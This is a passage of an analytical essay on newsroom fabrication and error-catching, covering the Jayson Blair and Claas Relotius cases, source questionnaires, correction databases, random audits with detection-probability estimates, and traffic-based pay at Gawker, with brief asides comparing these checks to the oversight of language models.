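Hernandez was in a much better position because she read the Times every day, knew whom to call there, and could prove her complaint by putting two articles side by side. Blair had been copying and inventing for months by then. It was partly luck that he copied from a former colleague.

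Only about one in ten people who found mistakes about themselves in a newspaper told the newspaper, according to research that Scott Maier, a journalism professor and former reporter, summarised in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* in 2009. Many of those who didn't thought the mistakes were too small to matter. Others believed a correction would do little good, or feared that the newspaper would retaliate.

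Maier used a method that Mitchell Charnley invented in 1936. Researchers clip articles from a newspaper and send each one to a person it cites, with a questionnaire asking what is wrong. Maier's main survey covered 4,800 local articles from 14 American newspapers. The questionnaire listed types of factual error, such as wrong names, dates and quotations, and asked about subjective faults, such as sensationalism. Respondents rated how serious each error was.

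Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, repeated the survey in two other countries during 2008.

| Country | Newspapers | Articles sent out | Response rate | Articles with a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 4,800 | 68% | 48% |
| Switzerland | 5 | 1,000 | 50% | 60% |
| Italy | 5 | 1,000 | 15% | 52% |

In the American survey, people said that 21 percent of the articles misquoted them. Counting subjective faults raises the share of American articles with an error from 48 to about 61 percent. The Italian response rate is too low for firm conclusions. Porlezza and colleagues also caution against ranking the countries, since Swiss respondents may have been less willing to overlook small mistakes. They cite a 2009 study of 14 Irish newspapers as well. Only 3.4 percent of the 134 people who replied rated the errors they found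 as serious, but when the researchers checked 54 items themselves, they found errors in more than half.

Maier then studied whether newspapers corrected their errors. According to Slate, this follow-up covered 3,600 articles from ten newspapers. About 69 percent of the people contacted replied, and they identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 articles. The newspapers had corrected 23 of those articles, or just under 2 percent. Respondents had reported the error to the newspaper in 130 cases, and those complaints produced four corrections. So 97 percent of the complaints led to no correction, which seems to be the origin of the 97 percent figure that Borel and colleagues cite for uncorrected errors in general.

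The researchers assumed, without checking, that the people in the articles were right about the errors. Reporters often dispute what sources call errors, and most of the mistakes were minor, with an average severity of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. Newspapers may have had good reasons to reject some of the 130 complaints, but even if half were unfounded, they corrected only about 6 percent of the rest. An editor therefore can't treat a lack of complaints or corrections as evidence that a reporter is accurate.

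People also tended to forgive the newspapers. Only 3 percent of the American respondents said they would be reluctant to be sources again. Somebody can therefore find an error, let it go and help the same reporter with the next article.

### What the Times found in 2005

Two years after Blair resigned, a second committee under Siegal examined how The New York Times could reduce errors and regain trust. Its report, *Preserving Our Readers' Trust*, said that one group had tested the e-mail addresses readers were supposed to use to contact the paper, "with dismal results". The committee concluded that it was harder to reach a responsible human being at the Times than at any other major American newspaper. It proposed adding a link to every online article so that readers could write to the reporter, and having one person receive all departmental e-mail and make sure the right editor saw it.

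The committee also found that many people in the newsroom believed fact-checking was "someone else's job". Coleman had similarly expected the editors above him at the Post to catch what he missed. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and researchers have also found it in teams of AI agents. The committee responded by dividing the work. Writers would answer for every fact, the editors handling their drafts would be responsible for overall accuracy and fairness, and copy editors would check facts that often go wrong, as time allowed.

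The committee rejected the idea of sending questionnaires to people the paper had written about, asking whether the article was accurate and fair. Some newspapers did this, much as Maier did, and it would probably have caught Blair. The committee thought that questionnaires would undercut reporters and let dishonest sources dispute accurate statements, and it doubted that the paper could run such a system consistently. Instead, it encouraged reporters to ask their sources for feedback, and left this "entirely in their hands".

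That arrangement is useful for honest reporters, but it lets a fabricator control the check. Glass had offered to call his sources for his fact-checker, and Blair was unlikely to ask Anguiano about a visit he had never made.

A few questionnaires could have been enough to expose Blair. Suppose the Times had picked seven of his 73 national articles at random and written to the main person in each. About half of the articles had problems. If two-thirds of the people replied, as in Maier's American survey, and half of those in a flawed article could tell that something was badly wrong, each questionnaire would have had a one-in-six chance of exposing him. The chance that at least one of the seven would expose him is 1 − (5/6)⁷, or about 72 percent. This estimate depends on a guess about how many people would notice a problem, since a person Blair had really interviewed would not know that he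 had copied another passage from a newspaper.

The committee's worry about dishonest sources was reasonable, but it applies mostly to questions about fairness. A newspaper could avoid much of the problem by asking sources only whether, when and where the reporter had spoken to them. A source might lie about that too, but the reporter could usually answer with a call record or a travel receipt.

### Tracking errors by pattern or by name

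The Times published almost 3,200 corrections in the year before the 2005 report. The committee recommended a database to record what kinds of errors occurred and why. Its purpose was "emphatically not" to produce counts or rates for individual journalists. The database would include journalists' names, but only department heads, the most senior editors and the editor running the system would see them.

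The committee's reasons were that raw counts can mislead, and that using them routinely in evaluations would cause resentment and make people less willing to help reduce errors. As an example of a misleading count, Brock told iMediaEthics about a reporter who made a fair number of mistakes while travelling constantly with the president and writing almost every day, with little time to check anything. Ten corrections in 400,000 words is also a much better record than ten in 30,000.

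A count of corrections also partly measures how willing people are to admit mistakes, which further supports the committee's position. Maier reports that when National Public Radio began a vigorous corrections policy, it published nearly as many corrections in a month as it previously had in two years. Slate suggests that the Times went from about one correction a day in 1982 to nine in 2004 at least partly because it invited readers to report errors. Punishing reporters for corrections gives them a reason to discourage complaints.

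But tracking only the types of error would not have revealed Blair. It would have shown misspelled names in one department and wrong facts in another, but not that the same reporter was responsible for them. The Boston Globe, which belonged to the same company, had been tracking error rates by byline for several years, according to iMediaEthics. Der Spiegel later recommended watching the accuracy of individual writers, the opposite of the Times committee's advice. Maier also notes research showing that errors fall when newspapers hold reporters and editors accountable for them.

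The Times's own experience supports keeping names in error records. Its database, which came into use only in the autumn of 2007 after an earlier version had failed, recorded who was responsible for each error. An editor borrowing a reporter could now ask Brock about the reporter's history. Poynter (2012) describes how Brock noticed that a freelancer's corrections were rising and discovered that several desks were assigning the freelancer work. The Times reduced the assignments, and the errors subsided. The freelancer was honest and overworked, but the errors were spread across departments, as Blair's had been.

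On balance, the database the Times eventually built was better than the principle the committee announced. An editor can adjust a writer's error rate for how much they write and how hard the subject is, and treat a rise as a reason to look more closely. If the writer is a language model, resentment is no longer a concern, but counts can still mislead, because a widely used model will attract more complaints than an obscure one with the same error rate. A low count would not rule out fabrication by either kind of writer, as Blair's record at the Globe shows.

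### The public editor

The first Siegal Committee had also recommended an ombudsman, which the Times called a public editor. Keller accepted the idea in July 2003. The paper had resisted it for years, fearing that an ombudsman would encourage nit-picking, damage morale and let other editors feel that they were no longer responsible for readers' interests. The public editor would review complaints, recommend corrections and publish commentary that editors could not censor. The appointment was initially for one year, and the public editor reported to Keller.

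Tifft welcomed the post as a single place for people to take complaints. But it could not have helped people like Anguiano and, judging by the 2005 e-mail test, it didn't make the rest of the paper easy to reach.

The public editors criticised the Times in its own pages. Daniel Okrent, the first, told the 2005 committee that anonymous sources damaged the paper's credibility with readers more than anything else. Clark Hoyt wrote about how often the paper misspelled names, including that of the family that owned it. In December 2016 Liz Spayd wrote that only two of the more than 20 Times reporters who had covered the presidential campaign were black (The Washington Times, 2016). The Times abolished the post in 2017.

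## Claas Relotius at Der Spiegel: prizes, a large checking department and a proposal for random audits

The New York Times relied mainly on reporters and their editors to get facts right. Der Spiegel, a German weekly news magazine, also had a documentation department that checked articles before publication. It employed about 80 people, some 50 of them as checkers, and was by far the largest of its kind at any German publication. The checkers still repeatedly passed articles in which Claas Relotius, a young reporter, had invented scenes, interviews and people. Juan Moreno, a freelance colleague, exposed him in December 2018.

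The main record is Der Spiegel's *Der Fall Relotius* (2019), the final report of a commission the magazine set up. Only one of its three members, the former newspaper editor Brigitte Fehrle, came from outside. Another, Clemens Höges, had helped to investigate Relotius in December 2018 and had not ruled out that Moreno's witnesses were lying. Columbia Journalism Review's *How Der Spiegel was deceived by a fabulist* (2019) doubted that Höges could be objective. But the report criticizes the magazine harshly and details how its managers failed to act. Its bigger weakness is that Relotius declined, through a lawyer, to speak to the commission.

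Relotius wrote or contributed to about 60 articles for Der Spiegel and its website, first as a freelancer and from April 2017 on staff. Fehrle wrote in *The Relotius Scandal*, a retrospective from three years later, that almost all of them turned out to be incorrect or completely false.

### One checker for the features section

Der Spiegel calls its checkers documentalists, and most of them specialise. According to *Organizing the newsroom for better and accurate investigative reporting*, they include physicists, lawyers, historians, military experts and scholars of Islam, and each article goes to the group that knows its subject.

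The features section was an exception because of a reorganisation in 2001. Der Spiegel closed a sister magazine that year and moved its reporters into a new section for reportage, meaning long narrative articles built on scenes. The sister magazine's documentalist moved with them. From then on, he and one half-time colleague checked the section's articles, whatever their subject or location. As a result, only one person normally checked an article by Relotius, although the department had 50 checkers.

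This checker rarely asked the specialists for help. Colleagues noticed that he marked unusually few corrections on manuscripts. He settled most questions by talking to the writers, so nobody else could tell what he had checked.

Checkers also did not have to verify descriptions of places and social settings in features as thoroughly as the facts in a news article. Höges defended this by saying it is difficult to verify what a man in the desert did one night. But Columbia Journalism Review reports that a spokesperson told The Wall Street Journal that checking at Der Spiegel "does not include contacting any subjects of articles". Some of Relotius's subjects were public figures whom a checker could have reached.

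Soft rules explain only part of the failure, because Relotius also got ordinary facts wrong. In 2017 he wrote about Fergus Falls, a small town in Minnesota that had voted for Donald Trump. Schuler points out in *Telling it like it is* that the article's distances, description of the landscape and percentage of Trump voters were wrong. A documentalist in Hamburg could have looked up the election result in minutes. Even after allowing for the softer rules, the commission found that the features checker had made glaring mistakes.

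The heads of the documentation department concluded in January 2019 that very careful checking could have exposed Relotius, but only if the checkers had been sceptical of him from the start. The department sometimes had only four hours to check a long article, though reporters could spend weeks on one.

### How Relotius avoided exposure

Relotius involved his colleagues in his research early and told them about his setbacks. In May 2017 he sent a draft to Guido Mingels, one of the heads of the section, and wrote that he was unhappy with it but could get no more from the sources. He added that he had been cautious about describing people's thoughts because he did not want to speculate. A message like that makes an editor think the writer is scrupulous.

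Relotius steered the documentalist who checked his work towards trivial points. He would ask him to recheck one detail he claimed to be unsure of, and tell him not to bother with another because the local police had confirmed it. If something was contradictory or impossible to verify, Relotius said he had seen it himself or read it in a file while on location. He told editors he had forgotten or mislaid recordings and notes. He also fabricated evidence, including e-mail addresses and Facebook accounts for people he had invented, as Stephen Glass had forged notes for his checkers at The New Republic.

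Relotius's choice of settings made his fabrication easier. Fehrle mentions inaccessible war zones, provincial America and prisons. Few people in such places would see a German magazine, and Relotius tried to keep it that way. The commission documented his attempts to influence the online publication or English translation of six articles. Michele Anderson, a resident of Fergus Falls, found out anyway. In April 2017 she asked Der Spiegel on Twitter why he had spent time there "if he was just going to write fiction", but nobody at the magazine noticed the tweet.

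Relotius also handled complaints about his own work. In July 2018 a reader who knew a lot about the death penalty sent him an annotated copy of his article about a woman who travels around the United States watching executions, which she suspected he had made up. He answered within a day, took her criticism seriously and said he still had more questions than answers about the subject. She later wrote that she had believed him even though he hadn't explained all the details, partly because he worked for Der Spiegel. According to her, the objections never reached his editors.

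When critical letters did reach the magazine, Relotius could often stop it from printing them. He told the letters desk that he was "clearly against" publishing one about his article on the American football player Colin Kaepernick, and none of his superiors intervened. He also avoided a recorded interview about his reporting for "Königskinder" ("Royal Children"), an article about two Syrian orphans, although colleagues at the website tried hard to get one.

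Relotius wrote readers' doubts into his articles. Klaus Brinkbäumer, the editor-in-chief until 2018, remembered wondering why a woman of almost a hundred who lived in the United States would comment on current German politics. The opening of another article, set in an Iraqi prison, seemed too perfect to Brinkbäumer, who had done such interviews himself. But Relotius had acknowledged both oddities in the articles, and Brinkbäumer let them pass.

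### Two warnings before Moreno

The commission found three clear warnings inside Der Spiegel and thought any of them could, in theory, have stopped Relotius. The first came on November 11, 2015, from a reader who edited trade magazines. Relotius had written about an Englishwoman who used a First World War grenade as a vase. The reader had checked the article with a simple Google search and listed the mistakes in an e-mail to the editor-in-chief's office.

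The secretaries forwarded the reader's message the same day to Brinkbäumer and to Matthias Geyer, who ran the features section. Brinkbäumer recalled passing it on to Geyer and asking him to reply. Geyer did not remember it and could not find it in his account, although the IT department was almost certain that it had arrived. The reader never got a reply, and neither editor asked the documentation department to look into it.

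This warning was weaker than the commission's description suggests. The woman and the grenade were real, and Relotius had been in contact with her. He had mostly copied dramatic details from British newspapers, including a false claim that the grenade was live. An editor who investigated would have found careless reporting and probably some copying, but not an invented person. The warning would still have been a good reason to check his next article more thoroughly.

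The second warning was much more serious. In February 2017 Relotius published "Löwenjungen" ("Lion Boys"), about two brothers whom the Islamic State had supposedly sent on suicide attacks. That April, a team from the company's television arm, Spiegel TV, went to Iraq and found one of the boys. He had a different name, was in a different prison, and was apparently not the other boy's brother. Unlike the boy in the article, he wanted to go home to his family.

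A senior colleague at Spiegel TV was certain that he had mentioned the discrepancies in passing to one of the heads of the features section, but he could not remember which one, and all of them denied knowing about it. Somebody must have told Relotius, because he came to the editing room and explained the discrepancies away. At his request, the filmmaker changed the boy's name to match the article. The television team did not pursue the matter, partly because they assumed that the documentation department had checked the article.

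Twenty months before Relotius confessed, Der Spiegel staff had met one of his subjects and knew that Relotius had described the man falsely. They treated this as a discrepancy for Relotius to explain.

### Moreno's investigation

In autumn 2018 Geyer assigned Moreno and Relotius to write an article together about Central American migrants heading for the United States. Moreno travelled with the migrants in Mexico, while Relotius was supposed to describe an armed militia waiting for them in Arizona. They called the article "Jaegers Grenze" ("Jaeger's Border") after one of the militiamen.

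On Tuesday, November 13, Moreno sent Relotius a list of problems with the draft and copied Geyer. Moreno did not yet suspect fabrication, and admired Relotius for getting access to a militia so quickly. The next day he saw the layout with its photographs. He searched American media and found that The New York Times had identified the man in the picture as Chris Maloof, not Jaeger. That evening he sent what he had found to the features checker and asked him to keep it confidential.

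The checker called on Thursday and said he was responsible only for normal verification and otherwise had to believe the author. He later confirmed this to the commission and added that Moreno had told him to throw the e-mail away. Moreno's request for secrecy made it harder for the checker to alert others. But he could still have checked the man's name, which was part of his ordinary work, or asked Relotius for proof.

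On Friday, November 16, Moreno telephoned Geyer and told him that Relotius had falsified parts of the article, which was already out in the digital edition. Geyer remembered replying that Moreno was executing either a colleague or himself. Moreno thought he had just been fired. Two days later he sent Geyer a long e-mail with photographs, names and Maloof's Instagram profile. The commission thought that an editor could have settled the matter that day by writing to Maloof or telephoning the photographer.

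Geyer instead had the e-mail passed to Relotius on November 19 and asked for a written response. Relotius delivered one the next day, but the editors did not show it to Moreno for almost three weeks. They also postponed a meeting until December because Relotius was going on holiday.

Moreno flew to the United States on November 29 for an assignment from the sports section, and used the trip to investigate at his own expense. On November 30 he drove about 700 kilometres from Las Vegas to meet Tim Foley, the militia leader whom Relotius had called Nailer. Foley did not recognise Relotius when Moreno showed him a photograph, and spent 29 minutes on video explaining what was wrong with the article.

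On the same day, two weeks after Moreno's first call, Der Spiegel published a cover story on climate change. Relotius had written its opening, its ending and a passage in the middle, supposedly from Kiribati, a Pacific island nation he had never visited. Geyer did not stop the article or cut the passages. He told the commission that Moreno's accusations concerned only one article at that point. Ullrich Fichtner, who was due to become an editor-in-chief in January and already acted as one, had read an early draft and assumed that somebody would talk to the checker. The two editors-in-chief still in office could have held the story, but nobody told them of the suspicion until December 17.

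Moreno met Maloof on December 4. Maloof also said he had never met Relotius, and he showed on camera that his hands did not have the tattoos described in the article. That evening, at a journalism prize ceremony, Relotius told colleagues that he was sad about Moreno's inquiries and that Moreno would probably lose his job.

Fichtner had both videos by December 8, and he and Geyer showed them to Relotius the next day. Relotius responded by showing them an e-mail from Foley's wife on his phone. She had written to him on December 3 to ask how he could publish a long story about the militia without having been there, but he had altered her message so that it seemed to confirm that he had met her husband.

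Fichtner found the forged e-mail convincing. On December 10 he told Moreno that Moreno was an interested party, and wondered aloud whether Moreno had paid the men in the videos. He also showed Moreno a second e-mail, supposedly from another militiaman. Moreno had a friend open an account whose address differed from the militiaman's by one digit, and sent the magazine a message from it confirming everything Relotius had said and adding "We killed three Mexicans today". The message showed how easily Relotius could have produced his evidence.

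On December 11 Moreno reported that Kaepernick's lawyer denied that Relotius had spoken to the player or his parents. He also suggested searching Relotius's work account for the original e-mail from Foley's wife. On the night before December 13 Özlem Gezer, another head of the features section, went to see Relotius and got him to talk. A few hours later the company opened the account and found the forgery, and Relotius confessed that afternoon. Der Spiegel published the story on December 19.

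### Why the editors distrusted Moreno

Fichtner defended his handling of the case by saying that he had felt like a judge with only circumstantial evidence, that Moreno had presented it badly, and that there was no way to know what the militiamen had said before the camera was running. Some caution was reasonable, since Foley and Maloof had reasons to deny what Relotius had written about them. But Fichtner was not as cautious about Relotius, who had at least as much at stake and had supplied an e-mail that nobody else had seen. Nobody looked for the original e-mail until about four weeks after Moreno's first call.

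The two men's positions at the magazine help to explain the difference. Relotius was the rising star of the section. Moreno was a freelancer whose contract could be ended at practically any time, and Fehrle writes that people suspected him of competitiveness and jealousy. Milton Coleman had thought the same of Courtland Milloy when Milloy doubted Janet Cooke's story. Moreno had also just quarrelled with Geyer over whether the article needed two authors, and had apologised for his vanity. This gave Geyer some reason to suspect his motives, but Moreno could still be right about the man's name whatever his motives were.

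Being an outsider may also have helped Moreno see the fraud. He had never met Relotius and had spoken to him by phone only once, and he told people this was one reason he could expose Relotius, Schuler reports. Everyone else described Relotius as modest and kind. Moreno was also the only person at the magazine who would have suffered if the article turned out to be false, because it carried his name too.

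### Prizes as a reward for approval

According to Der Spiegel's report, Relotius won about 40 awards, including four German Reporter Prizes. Lünenborg and Medeiros (2020) count 19 in *Journalism as an affective institution*. Neither source explains its count.

One jury praised Relotius's writing for its lightness and density, and for always disclosing its sources. The jurors had only the text to judge by and could not check whether those sources existed, so they were rewarding the appearance of transparency. They later said that checking the facts had been Der Spiegel's job.

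Some jurors may have been suspicious. Christian Krug, who edited the magazine Stern, wrote after the scandal that several Nannen Prize jurors had doubted that events could have happened as Relotius described them. He told the commission that Brinkbäumer, a fellow juror, had replied that the documentation department had checked the article. Brinkbäumer denied that anyone had questioned the facts, and the head of the Nannen journalism school supported him. Krug then toned down his account. Columbia Journalism Review's *Changes at Der Spiegel, soul-searching in German media* (2019) reports that a judge said Relotius had missed a prize in 2018 because his article seemed "too perfect". Hindsight can distort such recollections, so they are weak evidence that the jury came close to catching him.

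The editors wanted much the same things as the juries. Before Moreno and Relotius began their article, Geyer e-mailed them a description of the people they should find. The migrant should be a woman with a child, ideally from a wretched country, relying on a smuggler to cross the border. The man on the American side would "of course" have voted for Trump. Geyer wrote that if they found the right people, it would be the story of the year. Some staff said such detailed instructions were unusual.

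Relotius's colleagues praised the result. Mingels called "Königskinder" an "unbearably strong text" and wrote of another article that he could already see the film. But Dirk Kurbjuweit, a senior editor, was disappointed with an article he had commissioned, for which he had given Relotius people to contact and supervised the writing. He thought it lacked the quality of a story and was "no real Relotius". An accurate article could easily have got the same response. Kurbjuweit had noticed that Relotius wrote less well when somebody else supplied the contacts, but he did not ask why.

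Witnesses disagreed about whether the magazine deliberately pursued prizes. One reporter said two heads of the section had once told him that his articles were good but would not win prizes, and that the section was about winning them. Susanne Beyer, a former deputy editor-in-chief, said the chief editors had explicitly wanted prizes and put considerable pressure on the features section. She said Brinkbäumer had wanted to extend Geyer's contract by only one year, partly because the section was winning fewer prizes.

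Brinkbäumer rejected this. He said he had considered dissolving the section because it wrote too much about lonely roads in Afghanistan and too little about matters relevant to Germany. He also said that nobody had ever counted prizes, but added that the weekly Die Zeit had been well ahead in prizes in 2015 and 2016 and that Der Spiegel had since reversed this. He would probably have needed some sort of count to know that. The section's reporters told the commission as a group that prizes played no part in their work and that Geyer usually did not even congratulate the winners. One of them, interviewed alone, admitted that Relotius would probably have had a harder time in the section without his prizes.

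The denials are not very convincing, but the prizes cannot be the whole explanation. The other reporters in the section worked under the same pressure, and the commission found only one other proven fabricator at Der Spiegel, a contributor who also wrote for another publication's magazine. Relotius blamed a fear of failure that grew with each success. Hans Leyendecker, a well-known investigative reporter who once worked for Der Spiegel, replied that someone so privileged had no idea what pressure was.

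Prizes can do damage even if they tempt very few people to fabricate. Juries pick the most striking articles from the work of hundreds of reporters, which gives an advantage to a reporter who invents material. Each award also made it more awkward to question Relotius, and the checkers deferred to him even though the jurors relied on their work. Lünenborg and Medeiros studied 138 articles about the affair and found that his star status had apparently both intimidated and fascinated the checkers. Their evidence comes from press coverage, not from watching the checkers at work, but it fits what the features checker told Moreno.

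The same preference for a well-shaped story led other reporters to milder distortions. One described an adventurous search through the jungle for a German who claimed to be a tribal chief, and ended his article with a chance meeting in a shopping centre. He had actually run into the man there on the first day, before the search began. He told the commission that he had simply left out the first meeting.

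Ordinary readers did not demand any of this. Der Spiegel found in its own research that they read long articles more than short ones, whether the long ones were polished reportage or fact-filled cover stories. The magazine could have kept readers engaged without the kind of writing that won the approval of juries.

### What the commission proposed

The commission's most original proposal was a random audit, in which checkers would fully check a text chosen by chance. Every Wednesday, once the editors had planned the issue, a secretary would use an app to pick a page number. The checkers would then ask the author of the article on that page for notes, photographs, recordings, and contact details for everyone in the article and any translator or driver. They would report the result to a new ombuds office. The commission expected that someone like Relotius would then know that he would eventually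 be caught.

Relotius might have passed a badly run audit. Under the proposal, the author supplies the contact details, and Relotius had already shown that he could invent an e-mail address for a militiaman. Checkers would do better to find people themselves or to ask one person in the article how to reach another, as Moreno did when he reached Maloof through Foley. They would also have to contact those people, which the department did not previously do. The commission allowed an exception for confidential sources, and a fabricator could try to avoid checks by claiming confidentiality, as Cooke had.

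The same draw would select a second article each week for no checking at all. This was meant to reduce carelessness, because several people had told the commission that the department made writers lazy. One checker said that two or three of them would have no chance in the profession without it. If any article might go to print unchecked, each writer would have to work as if no one else would catch their mistakes. That could work on an honest writer who fears embarrassment, but it would not stop a fabricator, who already knows which parts are false. Der Spiegel would also print some mistakes that a checker would have caught.

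Other proposals dealt with the specific ways in which Relotius had escaped:

- Reporters would keep complete research files for at least two years, with contact details, photographs of the main people and proof that they had visited the places they described.
- Section heads or checkers would investigate complaints about facts, never the author of the article.
- Only section heads could ask colleagues to hold back a translation, and neither they nor authors could tell the letters desk to drop a critical letter.
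- Authors would have to request a full check before entering an article for a major prize, and could not enter one that failed to qualify.
- Before hiring a reporter, the magazine would check several published articles that the applicant had not chosen.

The prize rule is probably the most useful of these for the effort it takes, because it applies to few articles, and those are the ones in which writers have the most to gain from inventing material. It would also make the jurors right to assume that someone had checked the facts.

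### How likely an audit is to catch a fabricator

A simple calculation shows how much a random audit could achieve. Let *p* be the chance that the draw selects a given article, *q* the chance that an audit exposes a fabrication in an article it examines, and *n* the number of fabricated articles. Each of them exposes the writer with probability *pq*, so the writer gets away with all of them with probability (1 − *pq*)^*n*. The chance of at least one detection is therefore

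1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*

Suppose that the magazine audits one of the 60 articles in each issue at random, and that a reporter writes 60 fabricated articles over several years. If an audit always exposes fabrication, the chance of catching the reporter at least once is 1 − (59/60)^60, or about 63.5 percent. If an audit exposes fabrication only seven times in ten, the chance falls to about 50.5 percent.

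The chance of detection grows slowly. After the first 12 fabricated articles, even a perfect audit would have had only an 18 percent chance of catching the reporter. The audit would also rarely catch someone who fabricates occasionally. The other fabricator whom the commission identified had published 43 texts with Der Spiegel and its website, two of which contained serious fabrications. The chance of detecting at least one of those two is about 3 percent.

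Drawing a page number instead of an article makes long articles more likely to be audited, because they occupy more pages. If the 60 articles fill 120 pages, a six-page feature has a 6 in 120, or 1 in 20, chance of being chosen, three times the average. Over 60 features of that length, the chance of detection rises to about 95 percent with a perfect audit and 88 percent with one that works seven times in ten. The magazine would audit no more articles than before, although long ones take more time to check. Some of Relotius's articles were short, so his own risk would have been between the risks for drawing by article and for drawing by page with only six-page features.

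The formula assumes that audits are independent, which is optimistic if a writer can reuse a method that fooled an earlier audit. If three fabricators in ten could fool every audit and the other seven could fool none, the chance of catching a randomly chosen fabricator in the original example would fall from 50.5 to about 44 percent. Varying the checks would help, for instance by asking for travel receipts one week and telephoning the people in the article the next.

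The calculation also leaves out deterrence, the commission's main purpose. Being caught once would end a reporter's career, so even a small risk might deter someone tempted to fabricate. Relotius, however, had kept fabricating despite the risk that any subject or reader might expose him. Anyone auditing a language model in training, by contrast, would have to decide how large a penalty to build into its reward.

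### What Der Spiegel adopted

Der Spiegel ended the features section's special arrangement as soon as the scandal broke, before the commission made any recommendations. Specialists in the relevant subject now check each feature. The editorial staff later adopted stricter rules for research, documentation and writing, and reporters have to document their work more fully and in a form that others can verify. Fehrle argues that a case like this is no longer possible if everyone follows the rules, though she concedes that a pessimist might say only that faking has become harder. The pessimistic view seems closer to the truth, since Relotius broke the old rules too.

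The magazine also set up the ombuds office in 2019. SPIEGEL-Gruppe's complaints procedure, *Verfahrensordnung Hinweisgebersystem*, lists the office's members as a documentalist, the head of the legal department and Stefan Weigel, an editor who had sat on the commission. People who want to remain anonymous can write to an outside lawyer. The procedure forbids reprisals against anyone who reports a suspicion in good faith, even if it proves wrong.

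Such an office would have given Moreno someone to approach on November 16 other than the man who had edited the article and admired its author. Anonymity would not have helped him, because only the article's co-author was likely to know what he knew. All three members of the office also hold other jobs at the company, so the office is less independent than the ombudsman at The Washington Post. But a documentalist and a lawyer with no stake in the features section would probably have checked Maloof's name sooner than Geyer and Fichtner did.

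Fehrle's account of what changed at Der Spiegel doesn't mention the random audit, the weekly unchecked article or the full check before prize entries, so it is unclear whether the magazine ever introduced any of them. Some articles do go unchecked, but this is because Der Spiegel publishes more each day than the department has the staff to check, according to the Online News Association's *Case Study*. The checkers have experimented with an AI tool that makes a first pass through a text. Leaving articles unchecked for lack of staff doesn't have the effect the commission wanted. If writers can guess which articles will go unchecked, a fabricator can choose where to publish to avoid a check.

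The managers involved, Fichtner and Geyer, lost their promotions but stayed at the magazine in other editorial posts. Fichtner did not become editor-in-chief, and Geyer gave up the features section. The features checker left at his own request. Steffen Klusmann, the new editor-in-chief, said in March 2019 that neither Fichtner nor Geyer was personally responsible for the fraud. Nowak and Altmeppen (2020) analysed press coverage of the affair and found that Der Spiegel placed most of the responsibility on Relotius. He deserved most of the blame for the fabrications, but Geyer and Fichtner were responsible for printing the Kiribati passages two weeks after Moreno's call.

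## Traffic dashboards and headline tests: what audience metrics did to newsrooms

Before news moved online, most reporters had little idea how many people read a particular article. They learned whether it was good from editors, colleagues and, occasionally, prize juries. The historian Robert Darnton, who worked at The New York Times in the 1960s, recalled that "we really wrote for one another" (quoted in Christin, 2014, *When it comes to chasing clicks, journalists say one thing*). Newsrooms then gained audience metrics, which measure behaviour such as clicks, reading time and shares, and some publishers began to rank and pay their writers by them.

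If reporters invent things to please whoever rewards them, paying them by the click might lead them to invent more. Hardly anyone has measured whether it does.

### What a dashboard shows

Chartbeat sells software that tracks visitors to news sites. By 2015 its customers included 80 percent of the most-visited American publishers, according to *The Traffic Factories* (Petre, 2015). Caitlin Petre, a sociologist, observed the company's office for about five months and interviewed 16 of its employees. Chartbeat could review her quotations from its staff, and it removed two of the 29 and shortened three.

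The dashboard's most famous feature is a speedometer-like dial that shows how many people are on the site at that second. The page also shows how many are reading each article, which sites sent them and how many are using a phone. Three other figures are supposed to reward better journalism. Engaged time is the average time visitors spend actively using the site's pages, recirculation is the share of visitors who go on to a second page, and visitor frequency sorts visitors into new, returning and loyal.

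Users mostly watched the dial. Petre compares it to candy and the other three figures to vegetables. One Chartbeat employee admitted that editors were hooked because they worried constantly about traffic, not because engaged time attracted them.

The dial was also designed to make its users feel good. Each customer paid for a maximum number of simultaneous visitors, and the needle stuck when traffic went above that limit. A customer with a limit of 2,000 said that when the dial showed 1,999, her team liked to imagine that the real figure was 2,450 or 5,150. Chartbeat's staff knew about this and thought the excitement helped sell the product. They also tended to play down disappointing figures with customers. The counts were sound, but the company needed the approval of the people whose work it measured.

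### Rankings and pay at Gawker

Gawker Media, a network of blogs on subjects from celebrity gossip to sport, went further than most publishers in tying work to traffic. Petre interviewed 30 people there, most of them writers and editors, and watched the staff's online chats for five days in 2014. A screen in the office called the Big Board showed the company's most-read posts. Beside it, a leaderboard ranked writers by how many different people they had attracted in the previous 30 days, with green arrows for writers who were rising and red arrows for those who were falling.

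Pay depended on the same numbers. Each site had a monthly growth target, and if the site beat it, its editor got a bonus to share among the writers. The company also expected each writer to bring in at least 1,000 visitors for every $20 of salary, so a writer earning $4,000 a month needed 200,000 monthly visitors. Writers who fell short for long could lose their jobs.

Writers and editors responded by repeating whatever had worked. When a short post about a television finale did better than expected, an editor ordered another for the next morning: "I don't care what you write, but you need to cover it." They also posted as often as they could, because nobody could predict which posts would do well. One writer compared posts to lottery tickets and said writing so many left no time for longer articles that required reporting.

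Gawker had trouble rewarding anything it could not count. Its owner, Nick Denton, wanted writers to hold real conversations with readers, so managers told them to join the comments on at least 80 percent of their posts. Writers told Petre they could easily reach the target by typing "great point!"

Many staff nevertheless said they had more freedom at Gawker than they would have anywhere else, and some left for traditional publications and came back. Petre's later book on the same three companies, *All the News That's Fit to Click*, describes metrics as a form of managerial surveillance. Both can be true, since Gawker let its writers choose their subjects and style as long as their traffic grew.

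At the end of 2014 Denton blamed a decline in quality on the chase for traffic and wrote that his journalists had become "slaves to the Facebook algorithm". A small group of senior editors would now decide bonuses. Petre advised scepticism about the announcement, because Denton had promised to care less about traffic before and left the incentives much as they were. Digiday's *Publishers sour on traffic-based bonuses* reports that Vox also asked a site it had bought to stop paying by traffic.

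### The same numbers in other newsrooms

The New York Times was a Chartbeat customer too, but it did not let most of its reporters see the figures. Petre interviewed 20 people there between 2011 and 2015, though she could not observe the newsroom. Some of them feared that reporters who saw the figures would start writing about Angelina Jolie. Petre thinks a stronger reason for the restriction was that editors expected reporters to misread the figures and use them to challenge editors' decisions.

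Editors used the figures themselves when it suited them. When one reporter was unhappy about covering a World Series game for the baseball blog instead of the printed paper, an editor looked up old traffic data to show him that the blog would have more readers. Some reporters got around the restriction on access by looking over the shoulders of colleagues who had it. One editor said that a reporter's annual review depended on the number of stories on the front page, which is also a metric, but of editors' approval instead of readers' clicks.

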